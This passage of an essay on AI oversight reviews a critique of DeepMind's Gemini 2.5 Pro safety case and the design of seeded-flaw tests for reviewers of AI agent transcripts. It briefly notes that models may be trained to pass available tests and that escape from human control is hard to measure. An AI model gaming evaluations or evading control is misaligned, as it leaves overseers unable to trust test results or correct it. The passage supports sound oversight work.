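The reviewers praised DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly, but they couldn't tell what decision the safety case was for. They didn't know whether anyone had used it to approve Gemini 2.5 Pro or whether it was only research. It didn't define "severe harm", so they had to write their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. It also didn't explain whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind may have answered these questions in unpublished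 documents.

They also disputed the premise that severe harm requires exceptional concealment. In 2012, Knight Capital, a trading firm, installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In each case, one bad change passed through a privileged channel and ordinary controls failed to stop it, without anyone concealing anything. Both cases were accidents, and Knight's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. But the CrowdStrike failure cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone, which is enough to put the premise in doubt.

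About four months of one person's work was enough to find serious gaps in a leading company's argument, even from published documents. A board could afford that for every major model. These findings appeared in April 2026, long after people had begun using the model, so a board should commission its review before release. The reviewers also warn that a safety case can expire, because it relies on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are trying to improve. They recommend stating in the case which observations would invalidate it.

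Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outside auditors can verify much yet. Accountants can check a balance sheet against settled rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Developers may also have trained their models, intentionally or not, to do well on the available tests. An auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, but the board still has to decide whether passing them is evidence of safety.

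### How people and numbers adapt to being tested

Pistillo and colleagues concede that seeded-flaw tests probably overstate how many real problems reviewers catch, since reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. The laboratories in the 1985 study also behaved differently when they suspected one. Even perfectly disguised tests would overstate the catch rate, because planting faults makes them more common, and people are better at finding things that are common.

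In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to find tools in crowded images that resembled luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found much the same with professionals. They added images with known cancers to radiologists' normal screening work, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of those cancers. The radiologists missed 12% in a separate session in which half the images showed cancer.

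An examiner who plants faults in a fifth of all cases will get a score that overstates how well reviewers perform. If she plants them in only 1% of cases, she needs 2,000 cases to plant 20 faults. A company can easily supply that many AI agent transcripts, but it has far too few releases. But frequent tests may keep reviewers more alert, so a company could reasonably plant more faults than it needs for measurement and treat the score as an upper limit.

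Once a score affects bonuses or reputations, people will also find ways to raise it without improving oversight. Managers can choose easy faults. Reviewers can reject anything unusual, which raises both *d* and *f*. A team that knows a rehearsal is due this week can keep its best engineer on standby. In 2016 the US Government Accountability Office reported that when a contractor took over covert tests at some airports from the TSA's own staff, screeners did worse than earlier results had suggested. Outside examiners, unannounced dates, regular reporting of *f* and keeping results out of individual pay all make gaming harder.

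A planted flaw is also much easier to refuse than a real one, because no customer is waiting for the product and no executive is counting on it for his year's results. The examiner can add some of the missing pressure by having a senior manager argue for the planted proposal and ask the reviewer to reconsider, as he would for a real one. Thiokol's engineers would have passed an ordinary seeded-flaw test the night before *Challenger* flew, but their score would not have shown how their managers would respond to NASA's pressure.
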